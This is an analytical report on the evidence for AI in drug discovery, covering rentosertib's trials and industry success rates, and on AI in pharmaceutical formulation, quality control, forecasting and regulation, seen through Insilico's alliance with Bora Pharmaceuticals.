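The number of molecules made is arguably better evidence for the software than development time, because it doesn't depend on when a programme is considered to have started. Insilico Medicine says it makes and tests 60 to 200 molecules per programme, whereas chemists using older methods often make thousands.

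Insilico's candidates also seem to be of good quality. Zhavoronkov said none has failed the safety studies needed for an IND, whereas a 2010 paper put the usual failure rate at about 30%. At that rate, 13 candidates would all pass only about 1% of the time. But those 13 include only candidates that got through, and Insilico's earlier benchmarks left out molecules it had dropped for "strategic reasons". At least nine of the 22 candidates from 2021 to 2024 still had no clearance in August 2026, even though rentosertib went from candidate to human testing in about a year. Insilico may have abandoned some of them or be waiting for a partner to pay for the next step.

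### How much sooner would patients get the drug?

Suppose the arthritis tablet would normally take 12 to 15 years to get from target to pharmacy, and software halves the time spent on discovery but changes nothing else. The table uses the traditional discovery times that Insilico has quoted.

| Normal total | Normal discovery time | Time saved | New total | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years | 10.75 years | 10% |
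| 15 years | 4 years | 2 years | 13 years | 13% |
| 15 years | 4.5 years | 2.25 years | 12.75 years | 15% |

A cut from four years to one, the most generous reading of Insilico's announcement, would shorten a 15-year path by only 20%. Longer trials can easily cancel a saving of this size. The median length of clinical development rose by 1.1 years between 2024 and 2025, nearly as much as the smallest saving in the table.

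The cost savings are also limited. Trials account for roughly 80% of the cost of developing a drug, according to McKinsey figures cited in IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026), so halving all other costs would save about 10% of the total.

The last patient in rentosertib's phase 2a trial finished in August 2024, and the first patient in phase 3 took the drug on September 9, 2026. That gap of about 25 months was longer than the 18 months Insilico had spent finding the target and designing the molecule. If the phase 3 results come out in 2029, the drug will have taken about ten years to go from target to final results, not counting regulatory review. This would still be faster than usual, but partly because Insilico skipped a trial.

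Faster discovery may be valuable mainly because it allows more attempts. A company that can produce a candidate for a few million dollars can try more ideas and drop the poor ones early. Somebody still has to pay for trials of the remaining candidates, and Bora could hardly do that alone.

### Rentosertib's phase 2a trial

Insilico first tested rentosertib's safety in healthy people, including in a phase 1 trial with 78 participants that Ren and colleagues describe. It then ran a randomised, double-blind trial in 71 people with the lung disease IPF at 22 sites in China. Patients were randomly assigned to treatments, and neither they nor their doctors knew who got which.

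For 12 weeks, 18 patients took 30 mg once a day, 18 took 30 mg twice a day, 18 took 60 mg once a day, and 17 took a placebo. About half also took nintedanib or pirfenidone, the standard drugs for IPF, which slow the loss of lung function but don't restore it.

The trial's main aim was to check safety, and the results were reasonably good. Side effects were about equally common in all four groups, few were serious, and they went away when patients stopped taking the drug, according to *AI Meets IPF*. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium among the rarer problems. The trial treated only 54 patients for 12 weeks, which is too few patients and too short a time to reveal uncommon side effects or those that appear after a year.

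The result that attracted attention was the change in forced vital capacity (FVC), the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. FVC is usually a few litres and falls as the lungs scar. In the group taking 60 mg once a day, it rose by an average of 98.4 mL, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) of 10.9 to 185.9 mL. In the placebo group, it fell by 20.3 mL, with an interval from a fall of 116.1 mL to a rise of 75.6 mL.

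The drug's estimated effect is the difference between the two groups, about 119 mL. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives a range of about −10 to +250 mL for this difference, so the true effect could be very large for this disease or nothing. A real benefit is more likely than not on these numbers, but they fall just short of the usual standard for ruling out chance. The evidence is weaker still because Insilico tested three doses and emphasises the best one.

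The 30 mg twice-a-day group took the same daily total as the 60 mg group, so its result would be a useful check. Insilico describes the effect as dose-dependent, but its phase 3 announcement gives no FVC figure for the twice-a-day group.

FVC is also a noisy measurement, because it depends on how hard the patient blows. Two patients had readings that differed by more than 600 mL between screening and the start of treatment, five times the apparent effect of the drug. One was in the placebo group, where a 600 mL error in a single patient would move the average by 35 mL. The researchers sensibly repeated the analysis without these two patients, but the groups were still small.

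Other evidence from the trial supports this. Blood levels of COL1A1, a protein involved in making scar tissue, fell most in patients taking 60 mg, and patients whose levels fell further tended to gain more lung capacity. Patients on this dose gained lung capacity whether or not they also took a standard drug, though these subgroups were tiny. Quality-of-life data were "largely inconclusive", according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*, but measures of coughing improved on the highest dose.

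Insilico's interim report calls the trial "definitive clinical evidence" of efficacy. That claim is far too strong for a 12-week comparison of 18 patients with 17 others, in a disease where several drugs have failed late in development. Other experimental drugs have also produced early gains. Patients who took buloxibutid for 36 weeks gained 23 mL on average, while controls lost 114 mL, according to *ERS Congress 2025*. That gap is slightly larger than rentosertib's, although the trials are too different for a direct comparison.

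### The phase 3 trial

The phase 3 trial, GENESIS-IPF-3, should settle most of these doubts. It is again randomised and double-blind, and is led by Zuojun Xu of Peking Union Medical College Hospital. Insilico plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China and give them either rentosertib or a placebo once a day for 52 weeks. It expects the main results by 2029.

If Insilico divides the patients equally between the drug and the placebo, each group will have about nine times as many people as in phase 2a. Other things being equal, the range of uncertainty would be about a third as wide. An effect of 119 mL would then be easy to distinguish from chance, and a result near zero would be hard to dismiss. A year of treatment will also show whether the improvement lasts, which matters because the disease typically kills people within two to four years of diagnosis.

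Companies often run a larger phase 2b trial before phase 3 to choose the best dose and check that the effect is real. Feng Ren, Insilico's chief scientific officer, said the Chinese regulator let the company skip this step because of the drug's "remarkable efficacy". Skipping it saves time but makes phase 3 riskier, because Insilico is committing to a large trial based on results from very few patients.

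The trial also won't show how well rentosertib works outside China. The phase 2a investigators called for larger trials with patients from around the world. *AI Meets IPF* argues that the Chinese patients resembled those in a British study, and mentions a similar US phase 2a trial that was then enrolling. But Insilico has since made its US filing for the oral drug inactive, citing changes in its research strategy, so confirmation in American patients seems unlikely soon.

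### Success rates across the industry

One drug can't show whether AI improves the odds in general. In the best-known study of the question, *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues (2024) examined the pipelines of companies built around AI. The data company PitchBook later published very similar figures, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. Roland (2026) summarises the newest analysis, by the IQVIA Institute, in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*.

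| Analysis | Drugs covered | Phase 1 success | Phase 2 success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayatunga and colleagues | About two dozen molecules from AI-focused companies | 80–90% | About 40% |
| PitchBook, in BioSpace | AI-focused companies, with only 10 completed trials | 80–90% | 40% |
| IQVIA, in Roland | Programmes at small companies, with verified use of AI | 75% | On par with similar companies not using AI |

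The first two rows probably aren't independent, because their percentages are the same. They differ mainly in what they compare the 40% with. Jayatunga and colleagues consider 40% normal for phase 2, whereas PitchBook gives an industry average of 29%, which makes 40% look like an improvement. If 40% means four successes in ten trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%, so either reading could be wrong.

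IQVIA made a more careful comparison. It compared AI-enabled programmes with others at companies of similar size, and checked that the AI-enabled ones had used AI instead of relying on what companies reported. They had a substantial advantage in phase 1. But Roland describes the group as relatively small, without giving a number, and there are too few phase 3 results to analyse. Success rates across the industry did not change.

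A drug can pass phase 1 without treating the disease. It needs properties such as low toxicity and good absorption, which are roughly what Chemistry42 scores molecules for. Success in phase 2 depends much more on whether the target matters in the disease. The pattern so far suggests that AI has helped companies design better molecules but not yet choose better targets.

Most of the programmes in IQVIA's analysis used AI to design a molecule for a target that was already known, so PitchBook's suggestion that better target selection may explain the phase 1 results seems unlikely. The known targets might themselves explain part of the advantage, though. If earlier drugs have shown that people can tolerate having a protein blocked, the next drug against it has a better chance in phase 1, whether or not AI designed it.

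A higher success rate in phase 1 would still help. If it rose from 50% to 85% and later phases stayed the same, the overall chance of approval would rise from about 10% to 17%. A company would then need to take about six drugs into trials for each approval, instead of ten. Five of those six would still fail, many in the later, more expensive trials. ProMarket reports that the Boston Consulting Group, which produced the 2024 analysis, considered the net effect positive but modest.

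### Failures, and the closest to approval

Several of the best-known AI drugs have already failed, for quite different reasons. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) describes four:

- DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder from Exscientia and Sumitomo, became the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials in 2020. The exploratory research had taken less than 12 months. Sumitomo had abandoned it by January 2022, after it failed to meet the trial's criteria.
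- BenevolentAI's BEN-2293 missed its efficacy goals in 2023, and the company laid off up to 180 people.
- Recursion dropped REC-994 in 2025, despite an earlier positive signal in phase 2.
- Schrödinger stopped developing SGR-2921 in 2025 after two patients died from causes related to the treatment.

Most drugs fail, so four failures don't show that AI-designed drugs are worse than others. But DSP-1181 shows how little a fast start can matter, and REC-994 is a reason not to read too much into rentosertib's phase 2a result.

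The drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from Takeda. In September 2026 the FDA accepted Takeda's application for priority review, and a decision is due in the first quarter of 2027. Zasocitinib is also the best evidence that computational design can produce a better medicine. In a phase 3 trial it beat deucravacitinib, an approved drug that acts on the same target, TYK2. After 16 weeks, more than 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, over 2.5 times the rate on deucravacitinib. Because the two drugs share a target, the difference presumably comes from the molecule or its dose.

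If the FDA approves zasocitinib, some people will call it the first approved AI drug, and others will reasonably object. Nimbus Therapeutics and Schrödinger began work on it around 2016, mainly using physics-based calculations of how tightly molecules bind, and they didn't discover its target.

The FDA doesn't record whether a company used AI to discover a drug, so every count of AI-designed drugs depends on the counter's own definition. A 2026 conference abstract reported 117 AI-enabled drugs that had entered trials, while another tracker listed more than 173 programmes in clinical development. Sixty of the 117 had completed phase 1 and only eight had completed phase 2, though not necessarily successfully. Rentosertib is unusual because Insilico used AI to find both the target and the molecule, but it isn't the only AI-designed drug in phase 3. Generate:Biomedicines started a phase 3 trial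 of an antibody for severe asthma in December 2025.

Rentosertib would also have to compete with nintedanib and pirfenidone, which doctors already know. Those drugs will be hard to displace because they are about to become cheaper as their patents expire, according to a comment in Drug Discovery News' *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment*. A new drug would have a strong case at a much higher price if it restored lung function, but not if it only slowed the decline a little more.

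### What the sceptics doubt

Few sceptics deny that software can help chemists design molecules. According to IntuitionLabs, Derek Lowe, a chemist at Novartis, argues that drugs fail mostly because companies choose the wrong target or can't predict toxicity in people, and that AI has largely left both problems unsolved. The phase 2 figures fit this view. Even the paper on rentosertib's trial reported that AI-discovered drugs had failed in phase 2 about as often as others.

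One reply is that AI's ability to find good targets has hardly been tested, because companies have mostly used AI on known ones. Zhavoronkov makes a similar argument, describing rentosertib as proof that AI can produce a novel target and a novel molecule, and that the field is "no longer only a speed story". Rentosertib does show that an AI-chosen target can reach phase 3, but a single drug can't show that such targets succeed more often, even with a good result in 2029.

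Another reply is that the results come from old software. Insilico started work on rentosertib in 2019 and finished phase 2a five years later, so the trial tested the tools of 2019 to 2021. AI has improved greatly since then, and today's drug candidates may well be better. That is a fair reason not to treat the 40% as a permanent limit, but it isn't evidence that the rate has risen. At rentosertib's pace, a drug that a company starts designing now will finish phase 2a in late 2031.

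## What can AI improve in drug formulation and manufacturing?

AI can reduce the number of experiments needed to develop a tablet, which is the best supported of the improvements Bora hopes for. The evidence that AI prevents failed batches or human errors is much weaker, and regulators are still deciding how much drug factories may rely on it.

Bora Pharmaceuticals said in July that the alliance should speed up development and reduce batch failures, human error and investigation times. It didn't say which methods would achieve this or how large the improvements would be. It also gave no current figures for any of the four measures, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether they had improved.

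### Choosing the next experiment

Formulating the arthritis tablet means choosing the fillers, the amount of each ingredient, the pressure of the tablet press and so on. Ten such choices with three options each give 59,049 possible combinations, and a laboratory might have time to test a few dozen.

Changing one variable at a time is inefficient and can lead chemists to a false optimum, according to *Breaking the Boundaries of Bayesian Optimization Utilizing Continuous Chemistry Digital Twins*. For example, the best pressure for one filler may be wrong for another. The drug industry's usual alternative is "design of experiments", which changes several variables at once following a statistical plan.

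Bayesian optimisation instead uses the results so far to pick each new experiment. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes its two parts. A surrogate model predicts the result of every untried recipe and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. An acquisition function then scores each recipe using its prediction and uncertainty, and the laboratory tests the recipe with the highest score.

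A simple score is μ + κσ, where μ is the prediction, σ is its uncertainty and κ sets how strongly the search favors uncertain recipes. Suppose the model predicts that recipe A will release 85% of the drug within 30 minutes, give or take 2 points, and that recipe B will release 80%, give or take 10. With κ set to 1, A scores 87 and B scores 90, so the laboratory tries B. If B releases less than predicted, the model lowers its predictions for similar recipes, and the laboratory may well try A next.

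*Bayesian Optimization in Bioprocess Engineering* describes a project that used Bayesian optimization to make an antibody fragment more resistant to heat by adjusting eight ingredients in its solution. The project found the best recipe in 25 experiments, 61% to 80% fewer than the estimated 64 to 128 for conventional designs, although nobody ran the conventional designs to compare. The algorithm chose only the last five experiments, after 20 that were spread evenly across the possible recipes.

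According to *A data-driven evaluation of optimization techniques in cell culture media*, Bayesian searches rarely include controls such as repeat runs or a reference recipe. Without them, a laboratory can mistake a bad shipment of ingredients for a bad recipe. The study recommends adding the controls back, though this uses up some of the experiments that a Bayesian search saves.

### A tablet in six hours

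Researchers at the University of Strathclyde and several companies, including the drug makers AstraZeneca and UCB, describe a system that goes from measuring raw materials to making acceptable tablets in six hours (Abbas, Salehian et al., 2026, *Accelerated drug development using a digital formulator*). By their own comparison, it uses 65% less of the drug than state-of-the-art methods. That saving could matter more than the speed, because a new drug is scarce and expensive when formulators first receive it.

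The system first uses neural networks to predict, from properties such as density and particle size, which mix of fillers will flow well and still make a strong tablet. Robots then weigh out a ready-mixed powder, press it into tablets and break some of them to measure their strength. Bayesian optimisation adjusts the pressure until the tablets are strong enough to handle but porous enough to let water in. The team tried this on nine formulations of six drugs, and each needed only four to six experiments.

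The six hours covered only part of the job. The team fixed two of the ingredients in advance, and the robots adjusted only the pressure. Six hours is also too short to test whether a tablet will last two years on a shelf or how much of the drug will reach a patient's blood.

The drugs included aspirin and metformin, which formulators have handled for decades. A new molecule may make a powder unlike any in the networks' training data, and Abbas and colleagues expect the predictions to hold only within the range of that data. Their tablets all fell apart in water within 15 minutes, but a drug that barely dissolves, like some of Insilico's early TNIK molecules, could be poorly absorbed even if its tablet fell apart that quickly.

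Faster formulation brings a drug to patients sooner only if a trial is delayed by a lack of tablets. Early trials can often use a plain capsule, so formulators may have months to spare.

### Predicting quality from sensors

Factories traditionally test tablets after making them, when it is too late to save a bad batch. Sensors can detect problems earlier. A near-infrared spectrometer, for example, shines light on a powder and records how much comes back at each wavelength, which depends on what the powder contains. Engineers collect these readings for many samples, measure the same samples in a laboratory, and train a model to predict the laboratory result from the reading.

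The Strathclyde system includes a simple version. It scans every dose of powder and calculates how far the reading lies from the average, allowing for the normal variation between readings. A large distance suggests the drug and fillers haven't mixed evenly. The readings stayed close together, which suggests those powders were well mixed but doesn't show how often the sensor would catch a poorly mixed one.

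Its neural networks predict tablet strength from the properties of the ingredients and the pressure, rather than from live sensors. For drugs that were not in the training data, the predictions had a typical error of 0.40 megapascals, and the required strength was 2 megapascals. That is accurate enough to choose a first experiment, but it would be risky as the only check on a finished batch, because a tablet with a predicted strength of 2.2 megapascals could easily fall below the limit.

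### The problem of false alarms

Failed batches are rare, which makes them hard to predict. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 batches a year and 20 of them fail. It installs an alarm that catches 80% of the failures and wrongly flags 5% of the good batches.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch fails | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Batch is good | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 65 alarms are right. The other 49 are false because there are so many good batches to flag by mistake.

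The alarm's value depends mostly on the price of a batch. Suppose each false alarm costs $5,000 to investigate, a failed batch costs $100,000, and staff can rescue half of the failing batches they are warned about in time. The false alarms then cost $245,000 a year, and the eight rescued batches save $800,000. (Correct alarms add little cost, since the factory would have to investigate those batches anyway.) If a batch is worth only $20,000, the savings fall to $160,000 and the factory loses money. With these invented numbers, the alarm saves more than it costs when a batch is worth more than about $31,000, so it would suit expensive injections better than cheap generic tablets.

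The alarm would also create work where Bora wants to save time. Instead of 20 failures a year, the factory would investigate 69 cases, made up of 65 alarms and the four failures the alarm missed. Good batches would sit in the warehouse during these checks, and staff who find that three out of four alarms are false may stop taking them seriously.

Reducing false alarms improves the share of alarms that are correct far more than catching extra failures does. If the system flagged only 1% of good batches, about 16 of 26 alarms would be correct. If it caught 95% of failures but still flagged 5% of good batches, only 19 of 68 alarms would be correct.

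The factory would need a long time to find out how well the alarm works. Catching 16 of 20 failures is consistent with a true detection rate from about 56% to 94%. The factory also can't fairly test the alarm on the failures used to train it, so it would need another year of failed batches to test it on.

### Simulating a larger plant

A digital twin is a simulated copy of a process that combines equations for effects such as heat transfer and mixing with measurements from the real equipment. Engineers can use it to test a larger batch before they pay to make one.

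Some scale-up problems are easy to calculate. A vessel of the same shape but ten times as wide has 100 times the surface and 1,000 times the volume, so each litre has a tenth of the surface to lose heat through. A simulation can show how much more slowly engineers should add an ingredient to keep the mixture from overheating.

Powders are harder to simulate. Abbas and colleagues found that microcrystalline cellulose, a common filler, was the dominant ingredient in nearly all of their best recipes. But they warn that its behaviour depends on how fast the press squeezes it, so tablets may vary in strength on a high-speed production machine. A simulation based on slow laboratory pressing could miss this effect.

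They also used their models to simulate 16 versions of a drug that differed only in particle size. For the finest powder, the predicted flow score dropped from 6.5 in a tablet without any drug to 1.2 for the pure drug. A score below 2 means a powder is very sticky. A formulator could use this result to ask for coarser particles before anyone makes a batch. However, the team didn't make the 16 powders to check these predictions.

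When a drug is new, nobody has yet made the large batches needed to check the simulation. Digital twins may reduce the number of failed scale-up attempts, but Bora would still need to make full-size batches to prove the process to a regulator.

### Writing up what went wrong

GMP requires a factory to record and assess any departure from the approved procedure, such as a blender running four minutes too long. Staff write a deviation report, judge the risk to patients, look for the cause and decide how to stop it happening again. Much of this work is reading and writing, so language models are an obvious choice for it.

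Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, distinguishes finding and summarising similar past cases, which generative AI does well, from working out the cause of a new one. For example, a blender might have run too long because of a worn timer or because an operator misread the instructions. Old reports may suggest both causes, but someone still has to check the timer.

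According to *Large language models in healthcare quality management*, most of the evidence on language models in drug quality work comes from industry reports, with few peer-reviewed studies. *Assessment of the Efficiency of a ChatGPT-Based Tool, MyGenAssist* examined a related task, covering 122 drug-safety cases at the German company Bayer over four months. The tool saved Bayer's French team time on documents. It is therefore plausible that language models would also save time on deviation reports, but the study provides little evidence about whether the reports would be better.

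Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* describes how such a tool went wrong. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, advised a European drug company whose AI tool read descriptions of deviations and proposed a risk rating. The quality team approved every rating, and each looked reasonable. But when the company compared several months of results, it noticed that the tool had never rated a deviation at one site as high-risk. The tool had been trained on data from a plant that made sterile products, while this site did packaging. Because the site's descriptions lacked words such as "sterile", the tool rated serious problems as low or medium.

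Bora could easily repeat this mistake because its 11 facilities range from tablet plants to sterile filling lines. Asking a person to approve each output wouldn't be enough, since the people in Bhandari's case did that.

### Forecasting demand

Insilico also wants to make Bora's supply chain and distribution more efficient, which would probably include forecasting demand. A forecasting model learns from past sales, orders and seasonal patterns, and mainly helps the company keep less spare stock.

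Suppose Bora's monthly forecast for one of its generics has a typical error (standard deviation) of 200,000 tablets. To avoid running out in 95% of months, Bora needs about 330,000 spare tablets. If a better model halves the error, 165,000 are enough, and fewer tablets expire in the warehouse.

A model trained on past sales won't predict a sudden change in the market, such as the arrival of a new competitor to one of Bora's leading generics in November 2025. For contract work, Bora also depends on its customers' sales forecasts. *Large language models in healthcare quality management* cites advice to use language models in supply chains only for clerical tasks, with a person checking the results. Companies can follow this advice and still forecast sales with ordinary statistical models.

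### Why discovery software doesn't transfer directly

Factory data are very different from the genes, papers and molecular structures that PandaOmics and Chemistry42 learn from. 康 lists process readings, contamination signals and supply schedules. Formulation models also need different information from discovery models, because particle size and density depend on how the drug was crystallised and milled and can't be predicted from molecular structure alone.

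Discovery software can also learn from failures at little expense. Chemistry42 can reject thousands of molecules in a few days, whereas manufacturers try to avoid every bad batch and can't afford to make hundreds on purpose. Spread evenly over the roughly 110 molecules Bora handles in a quarter, 1,000 batches would give each molecule about nine, and more than four out of five molecules would have no failed batch to learn from.

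Pooling the records would help, but Bora bought many of its plants from other companies, so the plants probably use different equipment and may record the same fault in different ways. Customers may also refuse to let Bora combine their data.

Retrosynthesis is probably Insilico's closest existing skill to formulation and manufacturing, but it would help most with making the active ingredient, which isn't among the services Bora advertises. Insilico's experience in training small language models may be more useful to Bora, since a plant could run one on its own computers.

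In its announcement, Bora praises Insilico for designing molecules and moving them into development, but gives no example of a factory that uses Insilico's software. Bora also says that Insilico applies Pharma.AI to other industries, including advanced materials and agriculture. Materials research is arguably closer to formulation than target discovery is, but it is still very different from running a filling line. Insilico may have done manufacturing work that it hasn't publicised, though an announcement about AI in manufacturing would have been a good place to mention it.

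### What the rules already require

GMP rules apply to AI even where they don't mention it. A manufacturer must validate a process or computer system, which means showing evidence that it works reliably. After that, change control requires staff to assess and document any change before it takes effect. Europe's general GMP rules for computer systems date from 2011, and European Pharmaceutical Review calls the use of AI under them a regulatory grey zone.

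The FDA has already applied its existing rules to AI. In April 2026 it sent a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), to a small Michigan company that had used AI agents to write its product specifications and production records. The company hadn't validated its process before selling its products. It explained that the AI agent had never said validation was legally required. The FDA replied that an authorised person in the quality unit must review and clear anything an AI agent produces for GMP work.

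That factory also had insects and filth, so it is a poor comparison for Bora, but the same principle applies to large companies. Tina Kiang, an FDA official responsible for drug quality rules, told a conference that people remain responsible for decisions based on AI (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA official offers tips on leveraging AI in drug manufacturing*).

### The American guidance

The FDA's main document on the subject is a January 2025 draft, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. It covers AI used to support regulatory decisions about whether a drug is safe, effective or of good quality. Citeline's *Artificial Intelligence* describes the draft's seven-step process, which starts with the question the model should help answer and the model's exact role, called its "context of use". The company then plans and runs tests to show that the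 model is credible in that role.

For the arthritis tablet, a company might use a model to predict strength while still breaking sample tablets from every batch. It would presumably need less evidence for the model than if it wanted to stop breaking tablets altogether.

The FDA had not finalised the draft by October 20, 2026, according to its *Newly Added Guidance Documents*. In January, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) jointly published ten principles for AI in drug development (FDA, 2026), but these are much more general. The FDA's agenda for the year includes guidance on AI and quality in manufacturing, according to *FDA Guidance Plans for 2026*. *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that in July the FDA added guidance on checking AI-based software used in drug manufacturing to the agenda. Neither document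 had appeared by October 20, and the agenda doesn't oblige the FDA to publish them.

### Europe's draft limits

The European draft, *Annex 22*, is shorter and much stricter. The European Commission and PIC/S, an international group of medicines inspectorates, put it out for consultation in July 2025. It covers "critical" uses, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data reliability. For these uses, it accepts only models that stay fixed once in service and always give the same output for the same input. It says manufacturers should not use generative AI, language models or models that keep learning for critical work.

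The draft doesn't sort particular tools into categories, but the uses Bora might want would probably fall out like this:

| Use | Probable position under the draft |
|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation in the development laboratory | Mostly outside it; the company validates the final process as usual |
| Fixed model that accepts or rejects batches | Allowed after testing |
| Model that retrains itself during production | Not for critical uses |
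| Language model that summarises old deviations | Allowed if non-critical, with a qualified person responsible |
| Language model that decides a deviation's risk | Probably critical, so not allowed |
| Sales forecasting | Mostly outside it |

The best-supported use therefore also faces the fewest regulatory obstacles. Software can suggest a recipe for the arthritis tablet, and once the recipe is fixed, the factory can make the tablet without the software.

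For the models it does allow, the draft requires enough test data to give reliable results, and developers can't have used that data in training. The model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces. Drapeau points out that most companies have never measured how often their staff make mistakes, so they would have to do that first. Whenever the model or the process changes, the company must decide whether to test again. This is a particular burden for a CDMO, which regularly brings new products into its plants.

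Drapeau also argues that several of these tests don't work for language models from outside suppliers. A drug company can't prove that its test cases weren't in the training data, and the supplier may change the model without warning. Insilico could prevent such changes by giving Bora a fixed copy of a small model. But the draft would still bar that model from critical uses because it excludes language models by name.

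The EMA may not keep the ban. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the agency is reassessing its position. The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, and the EMA held a workshop on June 30 and July 1, 2026, to hear what safeguards might make these models acceptable. The annex itself was still a draft on November 4. The EMA had hoped to finish it by the end of 2026, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, put publication in early 2027.

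This matters to Bora outside Europe too. Manufacturers that export to the European Union must follow its GMP rules wherever their plants are, and Taiwan's regulator belongs to the inspectorates' group.

### How Bora compares with other companies

Bora's own AI programme, BORA AIM, is at an earlier stage than some of the work at larger drug companies.

| Company | Use of AI | Stage | Published result |
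|---|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca and UCB, with Strathclyde | Tablet formulation | Research | Four to six experiments per formulation |
| Bayer | Drug-safety documents | Used by its French team, with plans to extend it worldwide | Time saved in a study of 122 cases |
| Bhandari's unnamed client | Rating deviations | In use, with tighter controls | Underrated risks at one site |
| Bora | Engineering, quality and production | Tests of early versions planned in August 2026 | None |

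The comparison is a little unfair to Bora, which announced its plans only recently. Bayer, AstraZeneca and UCB also sell their own drugs, so they have fewer customers to ask for permission to use data. A better comparison would be with another large CDMO that had published its batch failure rates from before and after it introduced AI.

Plans to invest in AI are much easier to find than results. In a survey cited by European Pharmaceutical Review, 65% of respondents intended to invest within a year in AI for predictive maintenance, which uses sensor readings to identify machines that need repair before they break. This might be a sensible first project for Bora too, because a false alarm usually leads only to an unnecessary inspection and the data come from Bora's own machines.

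BORA AIM relies on software agents, which can carry out several steps by themselves. The European draft doesn't mention agents, but Drapeau reasons that an agent built on a language model counts as generative AI. If Bora's agents are built on language models, the draft would let them prepare documents for its quality staff but not decide whether a batch is fit to sell.
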